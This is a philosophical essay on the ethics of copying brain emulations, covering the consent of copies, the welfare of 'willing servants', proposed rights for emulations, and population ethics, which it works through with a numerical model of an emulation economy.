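If a copy can't repay its loan, the lender may want the hardware back, which would end the copy. Hanson expects emulations to accept this. In *Ems Like Alters?*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares the members of a clan to the "alters" of someone with multiple personalities. Alters seem to have their own beliefs, values and memories, yet the public accepts that clinicians try to get rid of them as quickly as possible. Hanson thinks this is because alters are easy to create and usually make a person less productive, and because people mind death less when new lives are easy to create. He predicts that clans will adopt whatever attitude to ending copies best supports their productivity.

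The comparison with alters is imperfect. Therapists often say they aim to integrate the personalities so that one person keeps the memories, but when a copy ends on Friday, its memories of the week may be lost.

Hanson's prediction also undermines the third premise. If a clan would come to accept endings whenever they were profitable, it would accept them even if each one were a terrible loss, so its acceptance is not evidence that endings are harmless. Hanson notes that poor cultures of ordinary humans have accepted mass slavery and the killing of unproductive old people. He uses these examples to show how flexible human morality is, but they also show that a culture's approval can justify very little.

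Ruth's copies might still be right about what it means for a copy to end. If she has always thought that losing a day's memories matters little, and would say so even with nothing to gain, her attitude deserves some respect. It deserves less if she adopted it after the clan worked out how much it costs to keep copies running.

### Willing servants

Another way to avoid wronging a worker is to create one who wants above all to serve. The philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes artificial persons to order. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe his argument that using the machine is permissible if the people it makes want to serve us more than they want anything else. Nobody would be forcing them to serve, and they would be getting what they most want.

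Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza test this idea with Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument. Its makers give it a deep desire to dive into the sun and intense pleasure at sending back its last observations. Sun Probe knows this and is happy with it. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission were trivial enough, Sun Probe's willingness to die for it would show a lack of self-respect, and it would be wrong to create such a mind. Adam Bales argues more generally that designing artificial minds to be willing servants violates their autonomy, even if they are content.

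Ruth is in a better position than Sun Probe because nobody designed her to like contracts. She acquired her values in an ordinary human life and had years to question them, and the lender only noticed that they suited him. So Bales's objection applies much less to her copies than to minds built or edited to be willing. It would apply more strongly if the lender adjusted the copies' moods before asking whether they were happy to continue.

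The worry about self-respect still applies to Ruth. Suppose one of her copies is asked to check a single clause and then end, because running it until evening would cost a few pence more. If it agrees cheerfully, we might admire its loyalty or think it values itself far too little. Schwitzgebel and Garza's test depends on how important the task is, and most of the work in this economy would be routine.

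Bradley and Saad say that creating willing servants may be objectionable if the servants have no chance to reflect on their values and change them. Ruth had that chance, and a copy of her keeps whatever she learned from it. But a copy that runs for one hour has no time to reconsider its values in its new circumstances, which are the ones that matter to it.

### Emma the emulation

Bradley and Saad make their own case with a brain emulation called Emma, who is much worse off than Ruth. They argue that aligning an artificial mind, which means making its goals fit human values, would easily wrong it if it has interests of its own. In their story, a company combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers and turns the result into a coherent mind through the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error. The company then deceives Emma to see what she will do, erases her memories and adjusts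 her brain whenever she chooses badly, and destroys many versions of her. About ten million more subjective years pass before customers can use her.

They identify ten wrongs in this. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and leaves her without a political voice. An ethical company would have to avoid or justify all ten, and show that it wasn't harming her in some other way, perhaps one that humans can't imagine.

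The company might try to get Emma's consent, but Bradley and Saad see several obstacles. Emma can't consent beforehand to the process that makes her capable of consenting. Her consent wouldn't be informed, because testing her depends on deceiving her. We should also demand stronger evidence of consent than usual when a treatment is harmful and mainly benefits others, as we do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. Because the process keeps altering her mind, her agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee that she would agree at the next.

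Ruth's case avoids some of these problems. She existed before her copies did, so the lender could ask her, and a faithful copy starts with the mind that agreed. But if making the first working emulation of her took many failed attempts, some of them may have produced confused or frightened versions of Ruth who couldn't confirm or withdraw what the human Ruth had signed. The demand for stronger evidence also applies to her, because the loans mainly benefit the lender.

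Bradley and Saad also argue that giving Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall wouldn't justify how the company treats her. They use an example from Schwitzgebel, in which someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't justify the theft by having once supported her pay rise. They add that a benefit to one mind can't make up for a wrong to another. If the first fifty emulations of Ruth suffered, the comfort of the later ones would not make up for it.

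Bradley and Saad don't claim that Emma's treatment is typical, and many of the wrongs done to her come from trying to reshape her. A market in unmodified copies could avoid the worst of the brainwashing. The copies might still be confined, watched, and given no say over the laws they live under.

### Would rights repair the argument?

The futurist George Dvorsky has proposed rights for emulations, including the rights to refuse shutdown and to choose whether to copy themselves. In *Random Rights Are Bad*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that most such rights would hurt the people they are supposed to help. If the law required every fast-food meal to come with free drinks and a waiter, cheap meals would disappear. Similarly, a right to live in real time could make a very slow emulation a thousand times more expensive to run, so fewer people would create one.

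But Hanson accepts that there are good reasons to stop anyone from forcing emulations into lives they didn't choose. In effect, this gives an emulation a veto over being copied. One of his readers commented that other rights needn't remove any options either, as long as emulations can waive them.

The right to quit is worth having only if it belongs to each of Ruth's copies after the split, so that she can't waive it for them. If she can sign away their right to quit on Monday, lenders will prefer borrowers who do so, and the right will soon protect nobody.

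A right to quit also requires a way to live after quitting. A copy that stops working but keeps running at full speed still owes 0.5 a day, but at a thousandth of that speed it owes only 0.0005. It could save 0.1 on one good day and spend it on 200 days of slow retirement. This is cheap enough that a lender could reasonably be required to fund it. However, the copy would experience those 200 days as less than five hours, and the world it knew would have changed by the end of them.

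A veto over further copying is harder to protect, because 101 people can now give permission to copy the same mind. If each had an independent 1% chance of accepting a terrible offer, the chance that at least one accepted would be 64%. Hanson suggests that some families of copies might want to centralise these decisions, so that no copy could make more on its own. That would protect the family from its most reckless member, but a copy could lose control over its own copying to a group of very similar people.

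If a copy can end its own life, that limits how low its total welfare can fall. By the formula used earlier, if the wage falls to 0.6, the copy's welfare is about −0.1 an hour, or about −95 over a thousand hours. If it ends its life after ten hours, its total is only about −1. But a copy might stay alive out of fear, or to protect the other copies. Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse to lend to anyone in a family if one of its copies had deliberately defaulted. If they treated ending one's life as a default, a miserable copy might go on living so that its siblings could borrow. And if a copy did end its life, a lender who had Monday's file could start another in its place.

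If enforced, these rights would remove many of the worst cases. They can't make up for a bad agreement on Monday, because a copy that quits has already lived the life it is quitting. They work best as a way to keep checking whether the copy still agrees.

### Permissible copying and better worlds

Ruth may do nothing wrong to her copies if four conditions hold: she knows how far wages might fall, she is willing to take any of the 101 places herself, nobody kept restarting her until she agreed, and each copy has a way out that it can afford. A copy that had bad luck could still regret the deal, but it would be hard to say that Ruth had wronged it. These conditions are demanding, and a lender competing for business has little reason to meet them unless the law requires it.

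The consent of Ruth's copies wouldn't settle what she owes to others. In the model, adding a hundred emulations to about 5,000 lowers the wage by 0.007, which costs the existing workers about 35 a day in total. None of them agreed to this. We usually treat such losses as an ordinary result of competition, but Ruth's decision could push a worker whose life was only just above neutral below it.

Consent is also weak evidence of whether the world is better with the copies in it. A firm that secretly made a hundred copies of Ruth and gave them wonderful lives might wrong her and still make the world better. If Ruth agreed to the copies and their lives turned out miserable, the world would probably be worse, even if nobody had acted wrongly.

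The copies' approval doesn't help with this comparison either. Suppose Ruth could have made ten copies with much higher incomes instead of a hundred with 0.6 each. The ten would have been glad to exist, as the hundred are. To choose between the two futures, we need to know how much an additional life is worth when it is only slightly better than neutral, and we can't learn that from either group's gladness.

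## The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

The simplest way to choose between Ruth's ten well-paid copies and her hundred poor ones is to add up how well they all do. On the total view, one world is better than another if the sum of welfare in it is greater. If $n$ people ever live, and $W_i$ is the lifetime welfare of person $i$, then the value of a world is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i = n\,\bar W$$

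where $\bar W$ is the average. As long as the average stays above zero, a large enough increase in $n$ can make up for any fall in it.

The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit stated in 1984. The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people who live very well, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion, while two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of two trillion. Parfit found this conclusion repugnant.

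Hanson imagines perhaps a trillion emulations on near-subsistence wages, which sounds a lot like Parfit's larger population. But the number of emulations depends on how many employers will pay for, whereas Parfit could make his population as large as he needed.

### Adding up the model economy

Suppose everyone in the model economy, humans included, has a neutral income of 0.5, equal to the running cost. An hour at income $y$ then has a welfare of $\ln(y/0.5)$, by the earlier formula. The results are very sensitive to the neutral income assumed. If emulations run at human speed, one hour of everyone's life adds up as follows.

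| World | Welfare of each emulation | All emulations | All 100 humans | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before copying | – | – | 300 | 300 |
| 625 emulations, wage 2.0 | 1.39 | 870 | 320 | 1,190 |
| 2,500 emulations, wage 1.0 | 0.69 | 1,730 | 390 | 2,120 |
| 10,000 emulations, wage 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 460 | 460 |

On the total view, all three worlds with emulations are better than the world before copying. The world at bare subsistence is the worst of the three. Its 10,000 emulations add nothing to total welfare, so it is better than the original world only because the human owners are richer.

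The last hundred copies lower total welfare. They earn only their running cost, so their own lives add nothing. By lowering the wage, they also shift about 25 units of income from the other emulations to the human owners. Because the emulations are very poor and the owners very rich, this shift reduces the emulations' welfare by about 50 units and raises the owners' by only about half a unit. The firms that order the copies have no reason to care about either effect.

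If wages and rents stay at market levels, total welfare peaks at about 2,250, when there are about 3,800 emulations and the wage is 0.81. Beyond that population, each extra copy reduces the existing emulations' welfare by more than the welfare it adds.

### What a planner would choose

A planner who cared only about the sum of welfare could also divide output differently. With the formula above, equal shares give the greatest sum for any fixed number of people. We can ignore the 100 humans, who would be less than 1% of the population. Labour's share of output, $a$, is one half in the model.

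If everyone consumes $c$, one more emulation adds its own welfare of $\ln(c/0.5)$. It also consumes $c$ but produces only $ac$, so the others have to give up $(1-a)c$ between them. At that level of consumption, each unit they give up costs $1/c$ in welfare, so their total loss is $1-a$. The planner should keep adding emulations until the gain equals the loss:

$$\ln\frac{c}{0.5} = 1-a \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = 0.5\,e^{\,1-a}$$

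When labour's share is one half, consumption should be $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times the neutral level. Each emulation then consumes 0.82, there are about 14,700 of them, and their total welfare is about 7,360, which is sixteen times the total under free copying.

The planner's world has more emulations than the Malthusian one, and each of them is better off. No firm would create the last 4,700, because at that population an extra emulation adds only 0.41 to output and costs 0.5 to run. The planner can support them by sharing the income from capital among everyone. Free copying doesn't even maximise the number of good lives. It stops at 10,000 emulations with exactly neutral lives, whereas equal shares would allow almost 40,000 to have lives slightly better than neutral.

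### The theory of optimum population

Economists have asked for more than a century how many people it would be best to have. Hilary Greaves notes in *Optimum population size* that nearly all the early writers wanted the highest average welfare, but Henry Sidgwick thought utilitarians should want the population to keep growing past that point, until total happiness reaches its maximum. James Meade worked out the economics in 1955, and Partha Dasgupta later gave the name "Meade rule" to the condition that an extra person's own welfare must balance the welfare others lose because she exists. The planner's rule above is a special case of the Meade rule.

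If people shared out a fixed stock of goods, labour's share would be zero, and the planner's rule would set consumption at about 2.7 times the neutral level. With other standard welfare curves, Greaves finds that the best level is between 1.5 and 2.25 times neutral. So on the total view, the best population would be poorer than many people expect, but its members' lives would be more than barely worth living.

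*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) uses this kind of result to make the total view less alarming. If crowding eventually makes welfare fall quickly, a less crowded world has more total welfare than the one critics imagine the view would require, where people fill the Earth and live in cramped rooms with just enough gruel. Greaves distinguishes the theoretical Repugnant Conclusion, which is about any population we can imagine, from a practical one about populations we could create. The total view implies the practical one only under unusual assumptions about how welfare falls as numbers rise.

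Those assumptions are less unusual for emulations than for humans. If doubling the number of workers nearly doubled output, crowding would hardly matter. If labour's share were 0.95 and 100 workers still produced 10 each, the planner's rule would put consumption only 5% above neutral, with more than $10^{27}$ emulations. An economy that can build equipment as fast as it copies workers might resemble this a little until it ran short of land or energy.

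The best population size is also very hard to estimate. In one of Greaves's examples, raising a single combination of constants from 11 to 6,300 moves the optimum from about 5,000 people to about 500 trillion. In the model economy, halving the neutral income quadruples the population the planner chooses.

### Could growth make up for it?

The table covers only one hour, but the total view counts all of history. Greaves gives the example of farmers who can eat their rice now or plant some of it for next year. The population size that is best this year may not be part of the best long-run plan.

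The Malthusian world produces twice as much as the world where the wage is 1.0, so its human owners could live on 25 each, like the owners in that world, and still have 2,500 units to invest. But if copying stays free, new equipment leads to more copying until the wage is back at 0.5. When capital has grown a hundredfold, there are a million emulations with neutral lives and 100 humans with an income of 5,000 each, and the sum of welfare is about 920. Multiplying the economy by a hundred has only doubled the sum, and all of the increase has gone to the humans.

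Growth would do far more good if somebody eventually limited copying or shared the rents. A supporter of the total view could then see the Malthusian period as an investment, though the emulations living through it might experience it as a thousand years or more.

### Parfit's population and a Malthusian one

Matching the 300 units of welfare that the original humans enjoy would take 30,000 people with a welfare of 0.01 each. Parfit can stipulate a population of 40,000. In the model, however, an emulation has a welfare of 0.01 when the wage is about 0.505, and at that wage employers want only 9,800 emulations, whose total welfare is 98.

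Parfit stipulates that his larger population has greater total welfare, but competition has no tendency to produce a greater total, because firms decide when to stop copying based on profit, not welfare. Someone can therefore accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still think that free copying would be a disaster.

### How much depends on the neutral level

The Malthusian world's advantage over the world before copying is about 160 units, spread over 10,000 emulations. That advantage would vanish if each emulation's welfare were −0.016 instead of zero, which would happen if their neutral income were 0.508, less than 2% above their running cost. If their neutral income were above about 0.524, total welfare would be negative, and on the total view an empty world would be better.

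The harm needn't be spread evenly. If 161 emulations, or 1.6% of the workforce, had a welfare of −1 and the rest were neutral, the Malthusian world would again be no better than the world before copying, and no employer would have a reason to notice the harm.

A small change in the other direction helps the Malthusian world just as much. If everyone's neutral income were 0.3, the sums for the three worlds with emulations would be about 1,560 at a wage of 2.0, 3,450 at 1.0 and 5,620 at 0.5. The Malthusian world would then be the best of the three, and free copying would stop at almost the best possible point for a market with these wages and rents.

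So the total view could rank the Malthusian world first or last depending on whether the neutral income is 0.3 or 0.51. Surveys of how people rate their lives give widely different estimates of the neutral point, so we can't use them to determine which figure is closer. If Tännsjö is right that comfortable lives today are only just above neutral, a small error about how emulations feel could easily reverse the ranking.

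### The case for accepting the conclusion

If the Repugnant Conclusion is false, the total view is false too, and we have much less reason to rely on these sums. Most philosophers who discuss the conclusion reject it. Huemer thinks the intuition behind their rejection is unreliable, for four reasons. When we compare the two populations, we may be asking which one we would rather live in, which ignores how many people get to live at all. We can't picture the difference between a million people and a billion. We also underestimate how much small amounts add up to. Few people would guess that folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times would make it about 18 million miles thick. And we may be unable to tell a slightly good life from a slightly bad one.

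The last point seems right, but it makes the total view hard to apply. If we can't tell whether a life is slightly good or slightly bad, we shouldn't be confident that a trillion such lives would be good.

Our difficulty imagining large numbers can't be the whole explanation either. In total, 400 people with a welfare of 0.01 each have a welfare of 4, which is more than that of one person with a welfare of 3, like an average human in the model before copying. We can picture 400 people quite well, and many of us would still choose the one good life.

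Huemer's main positive argument is a version of Parfit's stepwise argument, which reaches the conclusion through a series of apparent improvements. He also offers arguments that don't need those steps. In one, Sue can enjoy a music video and a cucumber sandwich. It seems just as good for her to have them one after the other, with a welfare of 10 for ten minutes, as to have them together, with a welfare of 20 for five. Suppose instead that Sue watches the video and ceases to exist, and then Mary, an exact duplicate of her, comes into existence and eats the sandwich. Huemer thinks this is as good as Sue having both, because each half contains an equally good experience. It also shouldn't matter if Sue and Mary have their five minutes at the same time. So two people at 10 are at least as good as one person at 20, and we can repeat this trade as many times as we like.

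When an employer replaces a tired task copy with a fresh one, roughly the same thing happens as in the case of Sue and Mary. That step should be easy to accept for someone who agrees with Hanson's emulations that ending a task copy is only a kind of forgetting, but someone who thinks the copy dies will say that something bad happened between the two halves. The step about Sue's sandwich is also open to doubt, because it assumes that a very good experience is worth the same as several mild ones at once. That is plausible for snacks but much less plausible for falling in love.

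Huemer also argues that good lives don't lose value when there are more of them. If anthropologists discovered that our species was much older than they had thought, we wouldn't have less reason to prevent its extinction. If it doesn't matter how many people lived before us, he argues, it shouldn't matter how many live at the same time. Misery also doesn't seem to matter less when it is common. If good lives lost value as they multiplied and bad lives didn't, then a population with a million happy people for every unhappy one could become bad just by growing.

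Huemer also thinks we are biased against people who don't exist yet. In his example, Jon and Mary, who have two children, ask a friend whether to have a third. The child would have a good life but make them slightly worse off, and the friend advises against it. They have the child anyway, and twenty years later the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born. The advice sounds reasonable and the later remark sounds outrageous, though the friend is making the same claim both times. Huemer concludes that we gave Sally too little weight when she was only a possibility. We could be making the same mistake about possible emulations. But our outrage isn't very good evidence of this bias. Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old girl who has a son, and thinks it would have been better if she had waited to have a child. Telling her son so would be just as rude as the remark about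 Sally.

### Can any theory avoid it?

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists agree that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. As a group, they explicitly take no position on whether to accept the conclusion itself, though their statement is sometimes mistaken for an endorsement of it. Some agree because they think the conclusion is true, and others because they think it is poorly defined or has no bearing on any choice we could face. They also point out that Parfit later called his own reasoning a "mistake", because we can't reject a strong argument merely by calling its conclusion implausible.

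In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) go further and argue that no plausible theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers usually compare two populations in isolation, but in practice we add people to a world that already contains others. Suppose that 10,000 emulations exist with a welfare of −1 each, and nobody can help them. We could add either a hundred people at 3 or a million people at 0.01. Adding the hundred would raise average welfare only to −0.96, while adding the million would raise it to zero. So even someone who cares only about average welfare should choose the million.

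If the million had a welfare of exactly zero, the average would still favour them over the hundred good lives, but the total wouldn't. Budolfson and Spears conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion is no worse a problem for the total view than for its best-known rival, the average view. They prove that many other theories have similar implications, including a "very repugnant" version in which the group we should add contains some terrible lives as well as the many slightly good ones. The basic proof doesn't cover critical-level views unless we adjust where their zero lies, but an extended version covers them too.

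The result weakens the case for rejecting the total view, but it doesn't make the Repugnant Conclusion easier to believe. In the example, adding the million raises the average because the existing emulations are so miserable. Someone could accept that and still object to replacing a happy population with a barely happy one when nobody else exists. If every theory has a repugnant implication, that might only mean we haven't found the right theory.

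### The case against

Arrhenius and Andersson point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2022) that the problem arises for any moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, so giving up utilitarianism doesn't remove it.

A common objection is that the total view treats people as containers for welfare. If we don't create an extra trillion emulations, nobody exists to miss out. Some philosophers therefore hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) describes a version of this view that ignores the welfare of anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes.

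This view doesn't help much with emulations. It implies that the Malthusian world is better than the world before copying, because the 100 humans are richer and nobody else counts. It would imply this even if every emulation were in agony. To avoid that result, we have to count the welfare of people we create, at least when it is negative. Some people accept this and still give no weight to creating good lives. Huemer replies that if creating a painful life is bad, it seems natural that creating a pleasant one is good.

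Another objection is that some good things are worth more than any amount of lesser ones. Parfit suggested that as we move from his small, happy population to the large, barely happy one, the best things in life disappear. Mozart's music goes first, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes" are left. If no quantity of muzak and potatoes can make up for the loss of Mozart, then we can't add up welfare as a single quantity, and the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion fails.

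But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we could line up days of gradually declining quality, each differing from the next by as little as a pinprick in the thumb. If enough of the best days are worth more than any number of the worst, then somewhere in the line there must be two almost identical kinds of day where enough of the better kind is worth more than any number of the other. Huemer adds that this view could make it more important for a few people to hear Mozart than for millions to have food and medicine.

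Even if the objection succeeds against Parfit's large population, it applies less directly to emulations, because a recording of Mozart or a virtual Venice would cost almost nothing to share. But task copies would still miss the goods that take years to achieve, and if nothing can make up for that loss, adding more copies won't help.

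## Average, critical-level and mixed views

On the total view, the Malthusian world is slightly better than the world before copying. Someone who doubts this might think that a world shouldn't count as better when the typical life in it is so much worse, or that a new life improves things only if it is well above neutral. Philosophers and economists have developed theories based on each of these ideas, and several that combine them.

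### The average view

On the average view, one world is better than another if its welfare per life is higher. If everyone in the model economy lives equally long, we can use welfare per hour in place of welfare per life. The average is 3.0 before copying. It drops to 1.6 when 625 emulations earn 2.0 each, to 0.8 when 2,500 earn 1.0, and to 0.05 when 10,000 earn 0.5. All three worlds with emulations are therefore worse than the one before copying.

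The average falls even though the humans are richer in each of these worlds and no emulation's life is below neutral. On the average view, adding a copy to the world before copying would make it worse even if her welfare were 2.9, simply because that is slightly lower than the original humans' welfare.

This creates a serious problem for the average view. Suppose we could add to the original 100 humans either ten miserable people, with a welfare of −5 each, or 10,000 people with slightly good lives, at 0.1 each. Adding the miserable people lowers the average to about 2.3, while adding the others lowers it to about 0.13. The average view therefore implies that it is better to add the miserable people.

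The view has a similar problem when average welfare is already negative. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) gives the example of two people with welfare levels of 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average to about −3.3, so on this view it is good to create someone whose life is not worth living.

They also show that the right choice can depend on how well people lived in the distant past. A parent with a welfare of 6 can spend money on a disabled child, raising the child's welfare from 0 to 5, or leave the child at 0 and have a second child with a welfare of 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid. If his welfare was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so the parent should help the first child. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so the parent should have the second. It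 is hard to believe that a parent, or a lender deciding whether to pay for another copy, needs to know Euclid's welfare to choose correctly.

The average has to include people who have died. If it covered only the living, painlessly killing everyone below the average would count as an improvement. Switching off all 10,000 emulations in the Malthusian world would raise the average among the living from 0.05 to 4.6. Blackorby and colleagues avoid this by evaluating complete histories, in which killing someone shortens their life but doesn't remove it from the average.

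With emulations, however, it isn't clear what counts as a complete life. Suppose 100 people each have 467,000 good waking hours, each hour worth 1 unit of welfare, and each person makes 10,000 task copies that enjoy one equally good hour and then end. On an average view, the copying makes the world drastically worse if every copy is a separate life, because average lifetime welfare falls from 467,000 to about 48, but slightly better if the copies are side branches of their originals' lives, because the average rises to 477,000.

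### Making extra lives count for less

In the 1980s, the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed compromises between the total and average views. On these variable-value views, good lives add value, but each one adds less as the population grows. In the simplest version, the value of a world with $n$ people and average welfare $\bar W$ is

$$V = \bar W\, g(n)$$

where $g(n)$ rises with $n$ but levels off. When there are few people, $g$ can be nearly proportional to $n$, which gives almost the same results as the total view. When there are very many, $g$ hardly changes and only the average matters. In another version of Hurka's, increases in average welfare can also count for less when the average is already high.

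One function with the right shape is $g(n) = kn/(k+n)$. The constant $k$ determines how large a population must be before extra people lose most of their value. The model economy's score depends heavily on $k$.

| World | $k$ = 100 | $k$ = 1,000 | $k$ = 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before copying | 150 | 272 | 297 |
| 625 emulations, wage 2.0 | 144 | 689 | 1,108 |
| 2,500 emulations, wage 1.0 | 79 | 590 | 1,686 |
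| 10,000 emulations, wage 0.5 | 5 | 41 | 229 |

The Malthusian world is the worst in every column, and it becomes better than the world before copying only when $k$ is above about 18,500. Any of the other three worlds could be the best. Blackorby and colleagues object that a view like this has to attach moral importance to particular population sizes, and it is hard to see how we would choose them. The number of people the solar system can support is not a good basis for $k$, because it limits which populations are possible without determining how good they are.

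### The weight of everyone else

The scores above ignore everyone outside the model economy. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that including them can make the average view behave very differently.

Suppose that $m$ people exist whatever we do, and that their average welfare is $c$. If we add $n$ people with an average welfare of $\bar W$, the overall average changes by

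$$\frac{n\bar W + mc}{n+m} - c = \frac{n(\bar W - c)}{n+m}$$

If $m$ is far larger than any population we could add, the denominator is almost the same whichever option we choose. The ranking then depends on $n(\bar W - c)$, so each new life counts for its own welfare minus $c$. In effect, we are adding up welfare again, but a life must have welfare above $c$, rather than above zero, to improve the world. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views behave the same way when the background population is large enough.

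Suppose the background population in the model has an average welfare of zero. With enough background lives, the average view ranks the four worlds as the total view does, so the Malthusian world comes out better than the world before copying. Only about 18,500 background lives are needed. The number is the same in the variable-value example because, with the function used there, the variable-value view ranks worlds exactly as the average view would if $k$ extra people existed with zero welfare.

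Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, conservatively assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year. A trillion emulations would be far fewer, but if their places were refilled with new task copies every five hours for a thousand subjective years, nearly $2 \times 10^{18}$ emulations would have lived in all, which is more than the estimate for mammals.

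The mammals also don't dominate if we measure populations by time lived instead of the number of lives. When Tarsney and Thomas weight animals by lifespan and by the number of neurons in the cortex, their estimate falls to the equivalent of about $10^{13}$ human lives of a hundred years. A trillion emulations running for a thousand subjective years each would add up to the same total. However, the background can matter without being vastly larger, since fewer than two background lives per inhabitant of the Malthusian world were enough to reverse the verdict in the model. The background also includes past fish and other vertebrates, and perhaps populations elsewhere in the universe that we could never affect.

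The background's average welfare is even harder to estimate than its size. If most of the background consists of small wild animals that die young, Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. In that case, supporters of the average view should judge a subsistence world roughly as supporters of the total view do, and might welcome some emulations with slightly bad lives. If most of the background consists of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be almost anything.

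Supporters of the average view could try to avoid these problems by averaging only over people whose lives are still to come. Tarsney and Thomas reply with an example in which two people follow this rule. The first can create either someone at welfare 0, who will die before the second person chooses, or someone at −1, who will live later. The second can then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

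If the first person creates the neutral life, the second ignores it and creates the one person at 6, for an average of 3 from the first person's point of view. If the first creates the miserable life, the second has to count it and creates three people at 5 to dilute it, for an average of 3.5. The first person therefore creates the miserable life, though both would have preferred the neutral life followed by three people at 5. It is a bad sign for the rule that people who agree completely about morality would create misery to influence each other.

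Averaging over everyone also makes us exploitable. In another of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, supporters of the total view in a distant galaxy create vast numbers of minds with almost neutral lives and send us proof. If we follow the average view, we then have to act much like supporters of the total view. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a weighty objection, since almost anyone can be exploited somehow. But this kind of exploitation would be much easier in a world where people can copy minds.

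### Critical levels

On a critical-level view, an added life makes a world better only if its welfare exceeds a set positive level, $\alpha$. The value of a world is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(W_i - \alpha) = n(\bar W - \alpha)$$

On a critical-level view, a life with welfare between zero and the critical level $\alpha$ is good for the person who lives it, but creating it makes the world worse. If $\alpha$ were zero, this would be the total view.

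One reason to hold a critical-level view is that it lets us compare outcomes without knowing how well people who are long dead, such as Euclid, lived. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, base critical-level views on this condition, which they call independence of the utilities of the dead. In their 2001 paper they argue for a stronger requirement, that we should be able to compare two outcomes without considering whether unaffected people exist at all. They imagine colonists on a distant planet who have lost contact with Earth and must make an important decision. It seems absurd that the colonists should need to know how many people live on Earth to make it.

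This requirement also explains why the critical level must be the same for every population. By definition, adding someone at the critical level leaves a world as good as it was. If we can ignore everyone the addition doesn't affect, this must stay true when we replace them with any other population.

The table shows the score of each world in the model economy at a critical level of 1. The last column gives the critical level below which that world would be better than the world before copying.

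| World | People | Sum of welfare | Score at a level of 1 | Better than before copying if the level is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before copying | 100 | 300 | 200 | – |
| 625 emulations, wage 2.0 | 725 | 1,190 | 460 | 1.42 |
| 2,500 emulations, wage 1.0 | 2,600 | 2,120 | −480 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 emulations, wage 0.5 | 10,100 | 460 | −9,640 | 0.016 |

Whether copying is an improvement depends on where wages settle within Hanson's range of up to four times the running cost. With a critical level of 1, the break-even wage is about 1.3, or 2.6 times the running cost. If the typical wage is 10% above the running cost, as Hanson has also guessed, the score is about −7,100. The bare-subsistence world scores higher than the world before copying only if the critical level is almost exactly zero.

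A supporter of a critical-level view needs to say what the level is. In the model, a welfare of 1 corresponds to an income of about 1.36, or 2.7 times the neutral income, but the theory doesn't require a critical level of 1 rather than 0.5 or 2. Raising the level makes it harder for large populations of mediocre lives to rank above smaller populations with better lives, but it also means that adding more of the lives people are glad to have counts as making the outcome worse.

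A positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it, but still leads to a similar conclusion. With a level of 1, just over 20,000 people with a welfare of 1.01 would be better than the original 100 humans at 3.0. This result is easier to accept because everyone in the larger population has a life comfortably above neutral, but they are still much worse off than the original 100.

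Task copies are as awkward for critical-level views as for average views. If each good hour counts as 1, a critical level suited to whole human lives might be 100,000. Adding a task copy that enjoys a single good hour would then make the world worse by 99,999, unless we count that hour as part of its original's life.

### The sadistic conclusion

Suppose again that the critical level is 1. Adding a thousand people with a welfare of −5 would lower the score by 6,000, because each is 6 below the critical level. Adding ten thousand people with a welfare of 0.1 would lower it by 9,000. Adding the thousand miserable people therefore lowers the score less.

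The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion: it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are worth living. The average view also implies it, as in the example of the ten people at −5, but only when other people already exist. Critical-level views imply it even when no one else exists.

Blackorby and colleagues accept the sadistic conclusion but think it is less terrible than it sounds, for two reasons. If the two groups are the same size, the slightly good lives are still better than the miserable ones. The slightly good lives become worse only if we keep adding more of them, and the theory already implies that each addition is bad. These reasons show that the conclusion follows naturally from having a critical level, but they won't persuade someone who thinks having one is a mistake.

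Their other reason is that we may never have to choose between such groups. If some available outcome has average welfare above the critical level, the best outcome will too, so we can choose that instead. A planner could do this in the model by holding the population at 625. But competing firms don't choose the best available outcome, and they may leave us with a choice between many mediocre lives and a few terrible ones. For example, a government that can't enforce a limit on copying might consider deterring it by publicly punishing a few emulations. A critical level of 1 could justify cruelty to a thousand of them if it prevented 10,000 slightly good lives.

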